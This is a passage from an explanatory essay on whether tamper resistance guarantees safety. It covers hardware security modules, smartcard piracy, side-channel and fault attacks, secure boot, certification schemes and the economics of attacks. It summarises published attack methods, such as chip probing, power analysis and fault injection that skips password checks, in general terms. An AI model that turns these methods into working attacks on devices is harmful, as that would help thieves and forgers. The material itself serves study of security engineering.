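# Is Tamper Resistance a Safety Guarantee, or Does It Only Raise the Cost of Misuse?

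## What does it mean to make a dangerous system hard to tamper with?

Tamper resistance is any property of a system that makes it harder for people to alter or misuse the system without permission. Engineers build it into bank cards, cash machines, phones, games consoles, cars, aircraft and nuclear weapons, and some AI developers are trying to build it into models that anyone can download. The idea predates computers. Navies weighted their codebooks so that they would sink if a crew facing capture threw them overboard, as Ross Anderson recounts in the textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance*, and Russian cipher clerks had pads made of cellulose nitrate, which burns furiously when lit.

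People who sell protected devices like to call them tamper-proof. The encyclopedia entry *Tamper Evidence* (Smith, 2011) says that the engineers who design them mostly treat that word as an aspiration and prefer to talk about particular techniques. For many products this difference in language is harmless. If someone defeats the lock on a printer cartridge, for example, the manufacturer loses a sale. But people may die when the lock is on a weapon, so anyone relying on it needs to know beforehand how much tampering it can withstand.

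### One car, several kinds of protection

A car that starts only with its own key illustrates the main kinds of protection. In many modern cars, the key holds a small radio transmitter and a secret code. The car and the key exchange coded messages, and a device called an immobiliser prevents the engine from starting unless the key's reply is correct.

That check is a form of access control, meaning the rules and mechanisms that decide who may use a system and for what. It stops a stranger from driving away, but not a thief who has stolen the key, because the key still gives the right reply. Strictly speaking, that thief hasn't tampered with the car either. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *tampering* as an intentional, unauthorised act that modifies a system, its behaviour or its data, and driving a car with a stolen key doesn't modify the car.

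A car thief without a key mostly faces physical barriers. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle rules that many countries share. Its *Regulation No 116* (2012) requires that a car's anti-theft lock, once engaged, be impossible to take apart without special tools, and that the lock's own parts cover any removable screws that would disable it. *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* (Weingart, 2000), a survey by an IBM engineer, compares this kind of protection to a bank vault and uses "tamper resistant" only for such barriers. Tamper resistance now commonly has a wider meaning that also includes codes, alarms and anything else that makes the attacker's work harder.

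The car alarm is an example of tamper response, an automatic reaction to detected tampering. UNECE rules require the horn to sound for 25 to 30 seconds, which helps only if someone nearby hears it and responds. An unattended device needs a stronger reaction, so designers often make it erase its secret data or disable itself.

Tamper evidence makes an alteration visible afterwards without preventing it. A dealer might put a brittle seal over the casing of the engine computer, so that opening the casing breaks the seal. Weingart describes a white paint that "bleeds" red when scratched. These methods can reveal very small intrusions, but only if someone inspects the device.

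In a modern car, software checks the key. Someone who can replace that software doesn't need a key, because the new program can accept any reply from a key, or no reply at all. Software integrity, the assurance that a system runs only code approved by its maker or operator, protects against this. But it depends on the hardware. Anderson points out that if a computer cannot resist physical tampering, an attacker can change the software.

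The remaining threat is what security engineers call an insider, someone who misuses legitimate access. A hotel valet, a company driver and a teenage son may all hold a valid key, and the immobiliser will start the engine for each of them whatever they intend. Access control can still help by limiting what each user may do. For example, a valet key can start the engine without opening the boot, and another key can cap the car's speed. Journey records can help to identify the culprit later. But a better immobiliser would not stop a driver with full permission from using the car as a weapon.

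### Picking the lock and bypassing it

An attacker can defeat a lock in two basic ways, whether it guards a garden shed or a nuclear warhead. One is to pick it, making it open as it would for the right key by guessing, copying or working out the code. The other is to bypass it and reach what it guards by another route. Weingart mentions thieves who got around the thick steel of cash machines by pulling the whole machine away with towing chains and a four-wheel-drive vehicle.

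UNECE's rules for car locks cover both, but in different language. The rules on picking set numerical minimums. A mechanical lock must have at least 1,000 key combinations. An electronic lock must have at least 50,000 variants and either use a code that changes after every operation or take at least ten days to search. Searching 50,000 variants in ten days means making 5,000 guesses a day, and someone guessing at that rate would have to stand beside a car for five days on average to open it.

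Under UNECE's rule against bypassing, nobody should be able to open, disable or destroy the device "rapidly and without attracting attention", for example with cheap, easily hidden tools that the general public can buy. UNECE doesn't specify how many minutes count as "rapidly" or how much the tools would cost. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 161* (2021), a newer rule on car locks, repeats this vague wording and the key numbers unchanged.

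It would be unfair to blame this on careless drafting, because designers can count the possible keys they designed but can't count in advance all the ways around a lock, some of which no one has thought of yet. Adding digits to the code makes picking the lock slower but doesn't block any of the ways around it.

If a car model has 1,000 key combinations spread evenly across its cars, a thief with one key has a one in a thousand chance of opening any particular car. If he tries that key on every car of the model he passes, he has a 50% chance of opening at least one after about 690 attempts. The owner of a given car can feel fairly secure, but it would be false to claim that no such car will ever open to the wrong key, even if the locks have no flaws.

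Thieves have since found a way around electronic keys. *Car Thieves Hacking the CAN Bus* (2023), a post on the blog Schneier on Security, reported that they were reaching cars' internal networks through the wires in the headlights or taillights. They then sent messages that made the car behave as if its key were nearby. They did not have to break the coded exchange between car and key, because their messages entered the network after that step.

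### Guarding against accident and guarding against people

Those thieves used the Controller Area Network (CAN), a shared line on which a car's many computers exchange short messages. It has excellent protection against errors. Every message ends with a 15-bit check number that the sender calculates from the contents. Each receiver repeats the calculation, and if the results differ, the receivers reject the message and the sender transmits it again. Bosch's *CAN Specification Version 2.0* (1991) gives the chance of a corrupted message going undetected as less than the message error rate multiplied by 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹.

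If a car sent 1,000 messages a second and electrical noise corrupted one in every thousand (both figures are illustrative), an undetected error would occur less than once in about 670 years of continuous driving, according to Bosch's bound.

The check number gives no protection against the thief at the headlight, because the rule for calculating it is public and a false message can carry a correct one every time. Nothing else in the message shows that it is false. In Bosch's design, a message carries a label for its meaning but no station address, any unit may transmit when the line is free, and engineers can add a new unit without changing the others. These choices made sense for wiring cars, but they also let a thief's device, once connected, transmit like any other unit.

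Bosch's number was sound, but it described a safety mechanism, which guards against accidents. Stopping the thief called for a security mechanism, which has to withstand someone trying to defeat it. One part can be both. A steering lock must not engage by accident while the engine is running, and it must keep working after 2,500 locking cycles in each direction. It must also hold out against thieves. Testers can check the wear requirement by running a machine and counting cycles, but no number of cycles will show whether the lock can resist a thief.

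The reason that a failure rate for accidents does not carry over can be put in a line of arithmetic. Let *p* be how often some condition arises (noise, heat, a knock, a stray message) and *f* the chance that the mechanism fails when it does. The overall risk of accidental failure is then an average across all the conditions:

*p*₁*f*₁ + *p*₂*f*₂ + *p*₃*f*₃ + …

A condition that always defeats the mechanism but arises only once in a billion hours adds almost nothing to this sum. If an attacker can create that condition, however, its *p* is irrelevant, and he can defeat the mechanism every time, however small the sum is. The risk he poses is the largest *f* among the conditions he can create.

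Redundancy also protects less well against deliberate tampering than against accidents. If two barriers each fail by chance one time in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will fail together one time in a million. But a person who has planned for both barriers can cause both to fail, so the failures are no longer independent and the probabilities cannot be multiplied this way.

Unlike storms and worn bearings, people also respond to defences. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) worked out in *Nature plays with dice* how to divide a fixed budget among several sites. They found it best to concentrate the money on priority sites when the danger is chance, but to spread it to strengthen the most vulnerable site when the danger is an adversary, because an adversary will look for whichever site the defender has neglected.

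Statistics about attacks still have some value, because real thieves are often ignorant, hurried or short of money, and most of them never find the worst-case attack. A car theft rate, however, depends on both the lock and the thieves active that year, so it can change when thieves learn something new even if the lock stays the same.

### Who is trying

If the risk depends on what an attacker can do, any assessment of a defence has to begin by describing the attacker. Security engineers call this description a threat model. It specifies which attackers, with what access and resources, the defence is meant to stop. In 1991, IBM engineers proposed a classification of attackers that others still quote, and *Tamper Resistance – a Cautionary Note* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) sets it out in full.

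Clever outsiders (class 1) are often very intelligent but may not know the system well. They have only moderately sophisticated equipment and tend to exploit existing weaknesses. Knowledgeable insiders (class 2) have specialised technical training and experience, and often own advanced instruments. They understand at least parts of the system and could gain access to most of it. Funded organisations (class 3) can assemble teams with complementary skills, analyse a system in depth, design new attacks and buy the best tools available. They may also recruit knowledgeable insiders.

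In the car example, a clever outsider might be a hobbyist who has read about a flaw in that model of car. A knowledgeable insider might be a former technician at the company that made the immobiliser, and a funded organisation might be a rival manufacturer or an intelligence service. IBM's term "insider" refers to knowledge and opportunity, so it covers people who have no permission to use the car as well as those who abuse the permission they have.

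Manufacturers designed products to these classes. By Anderson's account, an ordinary microcontroller is designed to block clever outsiders, while IBM's 4758, a security processor that banks used in the early 2000s, was designed and certified to block funded organisations. Anderson now calls the scheme a bit dated. Clever outsiders rent the equipment that once set funded organisations apart, and the organisations capable of a class 3 attack include commercial competitors and university research teams as well as national laboratories.

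The lines between IBM's classes of attacker had already blurred five years after IBM drew them. Anderson and Kuhn described machines that can cut and rebuild the wiring inside a chip. Each cost several million dollars, but attackers on small budgets were renting time on them from semiconductor companies. What attackers can hire therefore matters at least as much as what they own, and anyone who sorts them only by what they own will underestimate a determined attacker, who keeps going after the easy methods fail and will spend money, time or skill to succeed.

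### What a guarantee has to state

A safety guarantee is a claim that a certain harm will not happen, or that its probability will stay below a certain figure. The claim has a definite meaning only if it specifies the harm, the attacker, the attacker's access and the period it covers.

UNECE's sentence about car locks comes fairly close. The harm is that someone opens or disables the lock, which is narrower than the loss of the car, since a thief with a tow truck can take the car and leave the lock intact. The attacker has cheap, concealable tools from ordinary shops. As for access, he works where other people might notice him. The period is the least precise part, because "rapidly" could mean thirty seconds or ten minutes.

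How well a device resists tampering often depends on an attacker's access to it, which is easy to overlook. Anderson and Kuhn say the critical question is whether an opponent can get unsupervised access to the device. They give the example of a security module that banks used to protect customers' PINs. A service engineer could disable its alarms on one visit and take the secret keys on the next. The banks did not regard this as a problem because they kept the modules under observation and closely controlled service visits. Those safeguards would not protect a module that an attacker had in his own garage.

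The period matters because attackers improve while an installed device usually does not. Weingart warns that any judgement of physical security is "time dependent" and that evaluators must repeat it, and notes that the US standard for cryptographic hardware was due for review every five years. In NIST's entry for *anti-tamper*, the aim of such work on American defence systems is to prevent physical manipulation or to "delay exploitation" of critical information, so even a delay counts as success. A ten-year delay is as good as prevention for a military secret that will be obsolete by then, but it only postpones the danger from a hazard that will still be just as deadly.

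"Harder to tamper with" specifies none of the four. It is a comparison, so it is true of a lock that holds for a minute if the old one held for thirty seconds. It means that an attack now requires more money, time, skill or risk than before, but the attackers who matter may still be able to carry it out.

To guarantee that a dangerous system is safe, rather than claim only that it is harder to tamper with than another, its makers would have to show that a specified class of attacker with a given kind of access will not cause a specified harm, or that the probability of that harm will stay below a stated limit, for a stated time. Their evidence would have to cover attempts to bypass the protection as well as attempts to break it, and account for attackers who deliberately choose the worst case.

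## How do tamper-resistant devices work, and how do they fail?

Banks were early customers for tamper-resistant computers, and researchers have published a long record of how people broke into these devices. To check a PIN, a bank's computer needs the secret key used to calculate customers' PINs, and anyone who reads that key can work out the PINs of thousands of customers. Banks doubted that ordinary operating systems would keep such keys from bank staff. Starting in the 1970s, they and their suppliers moved the keys into hardware security modules, which are small, separate computers in strong metal cases.

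### Bank security modules

In the earliest modules, opening the lid tripped a switch that cut power to the memory chip, erasing the keys it held. Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* describes what followed as a series of attacks and repairs.

Some attacks needed no tools. Staff had to reload the master key after every repair, so banks kept a copy on paper or a removable chip, which a dishonest employee could duplicate. Banks responded by splitting the key into two or three parts, each held by a different department. But managers often gave all the parts to the visiting engineer to save themselves the bother. One engineer got them to type the parts into a laptop that recorded their keystrokes.

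Other attackers cut through the casing without lifting the lid. Makers added light sensors and tilt switches, but a service engineer could still disable those on one visit and take the keys on the next. By about 2000 the better makers had moved batteries and other serviceable parts outside a core sealed in hard, opaque epoxy resin. An attacker would have to drill or cut into the core, and the guard escorting the engineer was supposed to notice. Anderson doubts that a guard on the minimum wage would know which tools a specialist should be using. An attacker left alone for a short time could scrape the epoxy away with a knife and touch a probe to a chip. For the common ciphers, recording the signal on a single wire during the calculation is enough to recover the key.

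IBM's engineers had already tried winding fine wire through the epoxy, so that cutting into it would break a circuit and erase the keys. But an attacker could slowly sandblast the epoxy away until the wire showed, then connect a bypass around it. IBM later used a membrane printed with conducting tracks and embedded it in a material so similar that an attacker would struggle even to find the tracks.

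The memory chips could also retain keys that should have gone. After one module had held the same keys for some years, about 90% of the relevant bits came back when it was switched on. Designers learned to keep moving keys around the memory. The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* (2001) compares this to a screen saver. Cold also lets a chip hold its contents without power, for several seconds below about −20 °C and for minutes at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, which may be long enough to cut through the barrier and reconnect the chip elsewhere. X-rays can also fix the contents in place. The better modules therefore erase their keys if they detect cold or radiation.

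Each alarm makes the device less reliable. Aircraft holds can get as cold as −40 °C, so a module that destroys its keys when chilled may not survive delivery. Anderson's group bought modules on eBay and found that they didn't work when they arrived. A designer who sets the alarms to catch more attackers will also lose more modules to vibration, power surges and winter weather.

### The IBM 4758

IBM put these defences into the 4758, a card costing about $4,000 that fitted inside an ordinary PC. It also had aluminium shielding and a filter on the power supply, because a working chip leaks information through radio signals and changes in the current it draws. The 4758 was the first commercial product to pass the US government's highest level of tamper-resistance testing. Anderson and his students tried hard to break it between 2000 and 2005. They never found a way through the hardware, but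 they did get keys out of the card by sending it commands.

A bank's computer sends requests to a security module, for example to check a PIN or load a new key. Most owners of a 4758 ran IBM's Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), free banking software that was older than the card and kept many commands for compatibility with earlier machines. Bond and Anderson (2001), in *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems*, showed that sending such a module valid commands in an unexpected order can break its designer's security rules.

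In November 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton published a working attack of this kind. IBM had designed CCA so that sensitive operations needed at least two people. When a branch needed a new key, two security officers each typed in one part, and neither could work out the whole key. The attack let an insider with a single permission act alone. According to the University of Cambridge pages, the insider would need about 20 minutes of uninterrupted access, a $995 circuit board and about two days of computing.

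The attack used computing power to guess keys. The cipher it targeted has 2⁵⁶ possible keys, and trying them all at a million guesses a second would take more than two thousand years. Bond and Clayton got the module to produce thousands of encrypted values, each under a different key, and then checked each guess against all of them. This made each guess thousands of times more likely to succeed.

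A thief with the bank's PIN key could calculate PINs for tens of thousands of accounts. The bank would find no trace of the theft until customers complained about withdrawals they had not made.

According to the University of Cambridge pages, IBM replied that the method was infeasible in a realistic system because it assumed a bank would let an insider run any program he chose. This objection has some merit. The researchers themselves estimated that only three or four people in a bank would have had the necessary access, and Todd Arnold (2002) of IBM wrote on a security mailing list that nobody had reported a real attack by this method. But banks had bought the module largely to protect keys from insiders. If it was safe only while other controls kept insiders away from it, those controls provided much of the protection.

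IBM changed the software in February 2002 so that no single person could complete the operation. *A Note on EMV Secure Messaging in the IBM 4758 CCA* (Adida, Bond and colleagues, 2005) showed that IBM had since added two commands that again exposed keys and PINs. Anderson says such flaws were hard to stop because Visa occasionally required new operations, which brought new weaknesses to every maker's modules.

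One secure part therefore does not make the whole system secure. The 4758's casing could keep out a drill, but its software would release the keys to someone who sent the right requests. IBM's product was not unusually weak. In 2019 two researchers found a software flaw in a module from another maker, Gemalto, that let them install their own program and download all the module's secrets.

### Smartcards and the pay-TV pirates

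A bank can keep a security module in a guarded room, but anyone can take a smartcard home. The chip in a bank card or a phone's SIM is a complete small computer that draws its power from the reader, so it cannot detect or respond to an attack when it is out of the reader. Until about 1995, card makers' customers would not pay for serious protection. The cards' security relied on the chip being tiny, its design being secret and chip-testing tools being hard to get. When Anderson, then working as a banker, asked a salesman in 1986 why the cards were secure, the salesman replied that the machinery to make them cost $20 million.

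Satellite television changed this. Operators broadcast one scrambled signal across Europe and gave each subscriber a card to unscramble it. In 1993 they began to scramble *Star Trek*, which Germans had no legal way to buy, and many computer science students started looking for weaknesses. Ireland and Canada had no law yet against selling forged cards. Cards often shared a single secret key, so a pirate who extracted it from one could make any number of copies, whereas breaking a bank card opens only one account. Security engineers call an attack that works against every unit of the same design a class break.

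The first pay-TV pirates left the card's chip intact. Some operators issued cards that could receive every channel, then broadcast messages cancelling the ones a customer had not paid for, and customers blocked the messages. When operators fixed such flaws, pirates removed the chip's packaging and placed fine needles on its wiring to record the data passing through. Anderson and Kuhn prepared a working card for this kind of probing with $30 of supplies from a pharmacy.

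Operators then hid spare keys in each card's memory and switched to a new key whenever forged cards appeared. This cut off the pirates' customers until the pirates repeated the attack. Oliver Kömmerling, a chip analyst, defeated this defense by damaging one part of the chip so that it stepped through its whole memory, including the spare keys. The next cards had a second chip to do the decryption, and pirates tapped the wire between the two chips.

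In 1995 the chip maker STM covered its chips with a sensor mesh, a fine line that zigzagged across the top layer. If someone cut the line, the chip would overwrite its keys at the next power-up. The mesh made attacks much more expensive, but an attacker could still work through it while the power was off, using a focused ion beam machine, which can cut and rebuild a chip's wiring and rents for about a hundred dollars an hour.

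Power analysis bypasses the mesh because the attacker does not have to open the card. A chip draws slightly different amounts of current for different operations, and in 1998 Paul Kocher announced an efficient way to recover the key from measurements of that current. Every smartcard then on the market proved highly vulnerable, and the industry lost a couple of years developing countermeasures.

Attackers can also make a chip carry out a wrong instruction at a useful moment by briefly disturbing its power or timing signal, or by flashing light on the right transistors. Anderson and his colleague Sergei Skorobogatov did this with light in 2002, using a camera flashgun mounted on a microscope. A single instruction may decide whether a password is correct, so a fault there can make the chip accept a wrong one. Careful programmers allow for such faults. For instance, they have the card use up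 one of the permitted attempts before it checks a PIN, and restore the attempt only if the PIN is right.

A chip's reputation for security was little help to buyers. A European signals agency had described the Dallas DS5002FP and its sister chips as the most secure processors on general sale. The chip encrypted everything it kept in outside memory, and one version had a metal layer to protect it against probes. Anderson and Kuhn report that Kuhn broke it without attacking either the metal or the cipher. He fed the chip more than 300 trial instructions a second and watched its reactions until he could make it read out its own memory. The work took less than three months in a student laboratory and needed about $300 of equipment besides a PC, which made Kuhn only a "clever outsider" in IBM's classification of attackers.

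A senior official at a military agency read a draft of their paper and agreed that nobody could keep a chip's contents from a capable, motivated opponent. At most, a designer could "impose cost and delay".

In 2001 Anderson advised the chip maker Actel on a design that countered every attack he then knew of. About eight years later Skorobogatov read the chip's keys by recording the faint light that transistors give off as they switch, using a detector sold to amateur astronomers. Satellite operators never found an unbreakable card either. By Anderson's account, much of the reduction in their losses came from taking pirates to court and coordinating legal and technical measures.

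### Secure boot

Attackers may tamper with a device to extract a key or to replace its software. The usual defence against software replacement is secure boot, a start-up process in which each stage of software checks the signature of the next. The maker signs approved software with a private key. The device holds the matching public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot produce one.

When the device starts, the processor runs a small program stored in read-only memory at the factory. This program checks the signature on the next program, usually a loader, and runs the loader only if the signature is valid. The loader checks the operating system in the same way, and the operating system may go on to check applications. If every check works, the device will not run any later stage that an attacker has altered.

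Nothing checks the first boot program, so the maker has to make it read-only. An attacker who could rewrite it would remove its check on the next stage and load any software he liked. But the maker can't rewrite it either, so a flaw in it stays in every chip already sold until the owner replaces the hardware, whereas engineers can fix the loader or operating system with a signed update. Anderson mentions one such flaw in the iphone, called Checkm8, which a forensics company exploited to get into phones.

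Secure boot checks that the maker signed the software, but signed software can still have flaws. An old version with a known flaw keeps its valid signature, so an attacker can reinstall it unless the device also refuses outdated versions. A well-timed electrical fault may also make the processor skip the signature check, as it can with a password check.

### What a certificate covers

Few buyers can test a security module themselves, so governments set up schemes in which laboratories do it for them. The American standard for cryptographic equipment is FIPS 140. Independent accredited laboratories test each product and a joint US and Canadian programme reviews their results, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016, last reviewed November 2026). More than 1,000 products hold active certificates.

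FIPS 140 has four levels. Level 1 has no special requirements for the casing, and level 2 requires tamper evidence. Makers can reach level 3 by setting the circuit in epoxy, which Anderson says can sometimes be defeated with a Swiss army knife. Level 4 is much harder to reach, and few products have done so. The gap between levels 3 and 4 exists because IBM's engineers proposed six levels and the government adopted only the first three and the sixth. Many of the better commercial products fall in between, at what the industry calls "level 3.5", but no certificate exists for that level.

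The current version, FIPS 140-3, took effect in 2019. It refers to the international standard ISO/IEC 19790:2012 and adds a section on attacks such as power analysis, as Encryption Consulting's *FIPS 140-3* notes. The remaining certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, moved to a historical list on 21 September 2026, according to Ivezic's *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (2026). NIST had allowed their use in new systems only until then.

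Smartcard makers more often use the Common Criteria, an international scheme that governments last revised in 2022. A maker states what its product protects and against which threats, often following a template for that type of product, and pays a laboratory to check. Evaluation levels from 1 to 7 measure how rigorously the laboratory examined those claims, not how much the maker claimed. Anderson's later chapter *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020) gives the example of certified fax machines that do only what one would expect of a fax machine and do not encrypt faxes.

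Under both schemes, buyers need to check what the laboratory tested. The 4758's hardware and basic firmware had passed at level 4 and its operating system at level 3, but University of Cambridge researchers point out that nobody had validated CCA. IBM could therefore truthfully say that the attack did not affect its certification. Conversely, Anderson describes a smartcard whose operating system had a level 6 Common Criteria certificate but ran on a chip with no real defence against probing.

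A certificate also applies only to a particular version of a product. The British certifier warned in CESG's *Directory of Infosec Assured Products* (2001) that any later change, including a patch, could invalidate the certification. Buyers may therefore have to choose between certified software and up-to-date software. Hurst (2026) reports in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, released new algorithms in April 2025 and got the FIPS certificate about 19 months later.

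### Approved, then beaten with a paper clip

In *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, published in February 2008, Cambridge researchers Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson tested two of the most popular card terminals in British shops. They bought the terminals on eBay, and Visa had approved both. The makers had fitted lid switches, sensor meshes and epoxy, but mostly to protect the banks' secrets. The connection between card and terminal was unprotected, so a fraudster could tap it, record the card details and PIN, and make a magnetic-stripe copy for use abroad. The basic tool was a paper clip, and the recording equipment cost a couple of hundred pounds. According to the paper, as quoted in ITPro's *Chip and PIN terminals hacked*, the attack should have required $25,000.

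Neither terminal lost its approval. APACS, the banks' trade body, had approved one of them as "Common Criteria evaluated" on the basis of a secret report from a laboratory it would not name. GCHQ, the intelligence agency responsible for the scheme in Britain, did not know of the device because no one had submitted it for official certification.

Visa replied that the paper contained nothing new to it and that the researchers had not made clear how much work the attack took (Dunn, 2008). VeriFone (2008), which made one of the terminals, said the hardware had passed the specification of its day, which had since been revised twice. It also described the terminal as only one part of a shop's security. These are reasonable points about the engineering, but a customer disputing a withdrawal could not use them because the evaluation reports remained confidential.

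Anderson thinks such failures follow from the incentives. He calls security chips "a market for lemons" because buyers who can't judge quality choose the cheapest product with an acceptable certificate, so makers of better products can't recover their extra costs. Under the Common Criteria, makers also choose and pay the laboratory that evaluates their product, so they can look for a lenient one.

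His second charge is that many firms buy certified devices to protect themselves from blame. If a thief robs a bank's customer, the bank can argue that it followed industry standards and that an accredited laboratory had approved its equipment. In *Assurance and Sustainability* he calls the certifier's role in such a case a "liability shield". This gives the maker reason to do only what the laboratory requires, and the laboratory reason to require little. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) cites an unnamed sales engineer as saying that over 90% of their firm's customers for FIPS-enabled modules switched the certified mode off. The figure is second-hand, but it is what one would expect if customers were buying the certificate for compliance.

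Certifiers answer that government bodies supervise the laboratories. For example, NIST's programme reviews every submission, so a lenient laboratory cannot issue a FIPS certificate on its own. Anderson objects that under an earlier scheme, no European laboratory lost its licence for cutting corners. That is weak evidence, because it would also be true if supervisors had corrected problems early. But supervision can only ensure that laboratories test what the maker submitted, so it would not have helped with CCA, which was outside the evaluation.

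Audrey Dale, who headed the Common Criteria scheme in the United States, said in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that her office was working hard on makers' complaints. Jonathan Shapiro, one of the scheme's main critics, conceded in the same article that evaluation was no worse than other kinds of inspection, though he thought it was poor value. Britain stopped sponsoring Common Criteria certification in 2019.

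The 4758 is also evidence in favour of certification. Its level 4 certificate was a good guide to the hardware, which Anderson's group could not break in years of trying. The certificate did not show that a bank's cash machines were secure, but it would have helped a bank choose between two hardware devices.

### What the chips do well

Although he criticises tamper-resistant chips, Anderson lists several jobs that suit them. They can tie a service to one physical object. A subscriber may sell his pay-TV card to a neighbour, but the operator loses little as long as nobody can copy the card. They can keep count of value, so that someone who steals a postage meter gets only the credit left in it. They can also reduce the need to trust staff. A thief who takes the electronic key to a secure phone can pose as the key's owner only if he also has such a phone and nobody has reported the loss.

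Chips can protect the first stage of secure boot, which makes it hard for malicious software to survive a restart. This doesn't require the strongest physical protection, because the main attackers work through software. Manufacturers also use chips to stop a contract factory from making extra units for private sale, by issuing only one electronic credential for each device the factory delivers. Similar techniques help them detect counterfeit parts.

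In these jobs the chip provides a specific protection even when its surroundings can't be trusted. In several of them, breaking one device also causes only a small loss, unlike breaking one of the satellite operators' cards when they all shared a key.

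## How does the cost of an attack translate into protection?

A thief has no reason to spend $1,000 breaking into something worth $200. Much of the case for tamper resistance depends on this reasoning, which is sound as long as each break-in has to pay for itself. But the satellite pirates could sell copies of one broken card, so it hardly mattered if breaking it cost more than one subscription was worth.

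### When an attack pays

The cost of an attack has two parts. The one-time cost, *F*, covers finding a weakness, buying equipment and getting the method to work. The cost per use, *m*, covers whatever the attacker must do again for each target. If he attacks *n* targets, each one costs him *F*/*n* + *m*. He also risks punishment, which adds an expected penalty, *s*: the chance of conviction multiplied by the fine, or by whatever he would pay to stay out of prison. Against all this he sets his gain from a success, *V*, multiplied by his chance of success, *p*. If he wants money, he attacks when

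*pV* > *F*/*n* + *m* + *s*

Researchers who study the economics of computer crime use several versions of this condition. Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, model thieves who find one flaw in a widely used product and exploit it against many organisations. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, uses a simpler rule, that an attacker's average gain must exceed his cost. The average covers both failed and successful attacks, and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into cash.

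Suppose a forger needs $1,000,000 of research to break a certain design of payment card. Each forged card then costs him $20 to make and brings in $200. Assume that every card works and nobody catches him (*p* = 1 and *s* = 0). A single forged card would cost him $1,000,020 and earn $200. He breaks even at about 5,560 cards, because each contributes $180 towards the research. At 100,000 cards, his average cost per card, including research, is $30, and he makes a profit of $17 million.

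The card's maker can raise either the research cost or the cost per use. Doubling the research cost to $2,000,000 doubles the break-even point to about 11,100 cards. That may deter a small gang, but a forger with 100,000 customers would still pay just $40 a card. Raising the cost per use above $200 makes the forgery unprofitable at any volume.

In practice, *V* is often lower than the victim's loss. A bank can reverse most transfers once it discovers a fraud, so a thief with stolen passwords needs accomplices to move the money on quickly, and each accomplice can be used for only one or two transfers. Herley cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners $2.7 million.

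Finding worthwhile targets costs money too. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to make a profit, he has to find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among the worthwhile targets than among everyone else. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley give an everyday example in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Knowing the name of someone's dog will occasionally get an attacker into that person's bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

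Some evidence suggests that one-time costs hold real attackers back. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams reasoned that if developing an attack is expensive, mass attackers will put off developing new ones. They predicted that these attackers would exploit only one flaw in each version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to use, and be slow to adopt new ones. They found this pattern in two million attack signatures. The result covers attackers who hit many targets at once, so it can't be used to predict the behavior of someone who has picked a particular victim.

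### Class breaks

The formula also shows why a class break is so damaging. The attacker pays *F* once, *m* is small, and *n* can be as large as the number of units sold. Schneier's *Class Breaks* compares two kinds of door lock. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and the attacker has to start again at the next door. But an attacker who finds a design flaw in a hotel's electronic locks may be able to make a card that opens every door. If he publishes his software, people without his skill can do the same.

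Herley calls an attack scalable if its cost grows much more slowly than the number of targets, so doubling the targets adds very little to the cost. Most attacks are not scalable, including any that require the attacker to be near each victim or to study each one separately.

A maker can turn a scalable attack into an unscalable one by giving each device its own key. In the forgery example, suppose the million dollars buys a method of reading the key out of a card. The forger needs to use the method only once if every card shares that key, but he has to repeat it for each card he wants to copy if the keys differ. Separate keys make the first card no harder to break, but at, say, $5,000 of laboratory time per card, they raise *m* from $20 to $5,020, so he loses money on every copy.

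However, unique keys don't protect against an attack that doesn't need the key. The car thieves who sent false messages through the headlight wiring could use the same device on car after car, even though each car had its own electronic key.

European evaluators who test smartcards under the Common Criteria already separate the one-time effort of developing an attack from the effort of each later use. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, sets out the rules in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). A laboratory gives an attack points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, sample cards and equipment it requires. The laboratory scores "identification", which means creating the attack and showing that it works, separately from "exploitation", which means repeating it on another card with the first attacker's instructions. GlobalPlatform (2026),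 an industry body for secure chips, notes that the general Common Criteria method combines the two phases.

Suppose an expert needs more than a month to break a card, using public information, a few samples and a workbench that costs between €10,000 and €200,000. Identification scores 5 points for time, 5 for expertise and 3 for equipment, for a total of 13. If the attack reveals a master key common to all the cards, exploitation normally adds no points, because the instructions can include the key. Thirteen points is too low for any rating. If each card has its own key, and an expert needs several days and the same workbench to extract it, exploitation adds 12 points. The total of 25 earns a "moderate" rating, and "high" begins at 31.

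This scheme is weak because the final rating depends only on the total. A card with a shared master key could also reach 25 points if the first break required several kinds of expert, closely guarded design information and several very expensive machines. A buyer would see "moderate" in both cases, but one success would compromise every card that shared the key, whereas an attacker would need days for each card with its own key. Anyone who relies on such a rating should ask for the two scores separately.

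### How long an attack stays useful

The forger has to sell about 5,560 cards before somebody stops him. Schechter and Smith include the risk of being stopped in their model. Each time a thief uses a secret flaw, there is some chance, *d*, that defenders notice how he got in and fix the flaw everywhere. He gets 1/*d* uses on average, so the flaw is worth his expected profit per theft divided by *d*.

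If each forged card had a one in 1,000 chance of exposing the method, the flaw would be worth only $180,000 to the forger, and he would not spend $1,000,000 to find it. Doubling the chance of detection would halve that value. A maker can therefore deter this forger by noticing forgeries quickly and fixing the flaw, without making the card harder to break.

This works only if a repair can reach the devices, which it can't when the flaw is in read-only memory. A thief may also attack all his targets at once, before anyone can prepare a repair. Schechter and Smith assume that such a thief loses everything if any one break-in gives him away. If each extra target adds a tenth of a percentage point to that risk and all are worth the same, his best plan is to attack about 500 of them, which leaves him an even chance of keeping the proceeds.

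A thief who has got past one copy of a standard alarm system runs hardly any extra risk from the next. To keep that risk high, the authors recommend that organisations vary their defences and share what they learn from attacks.

### Theft and catastrophe

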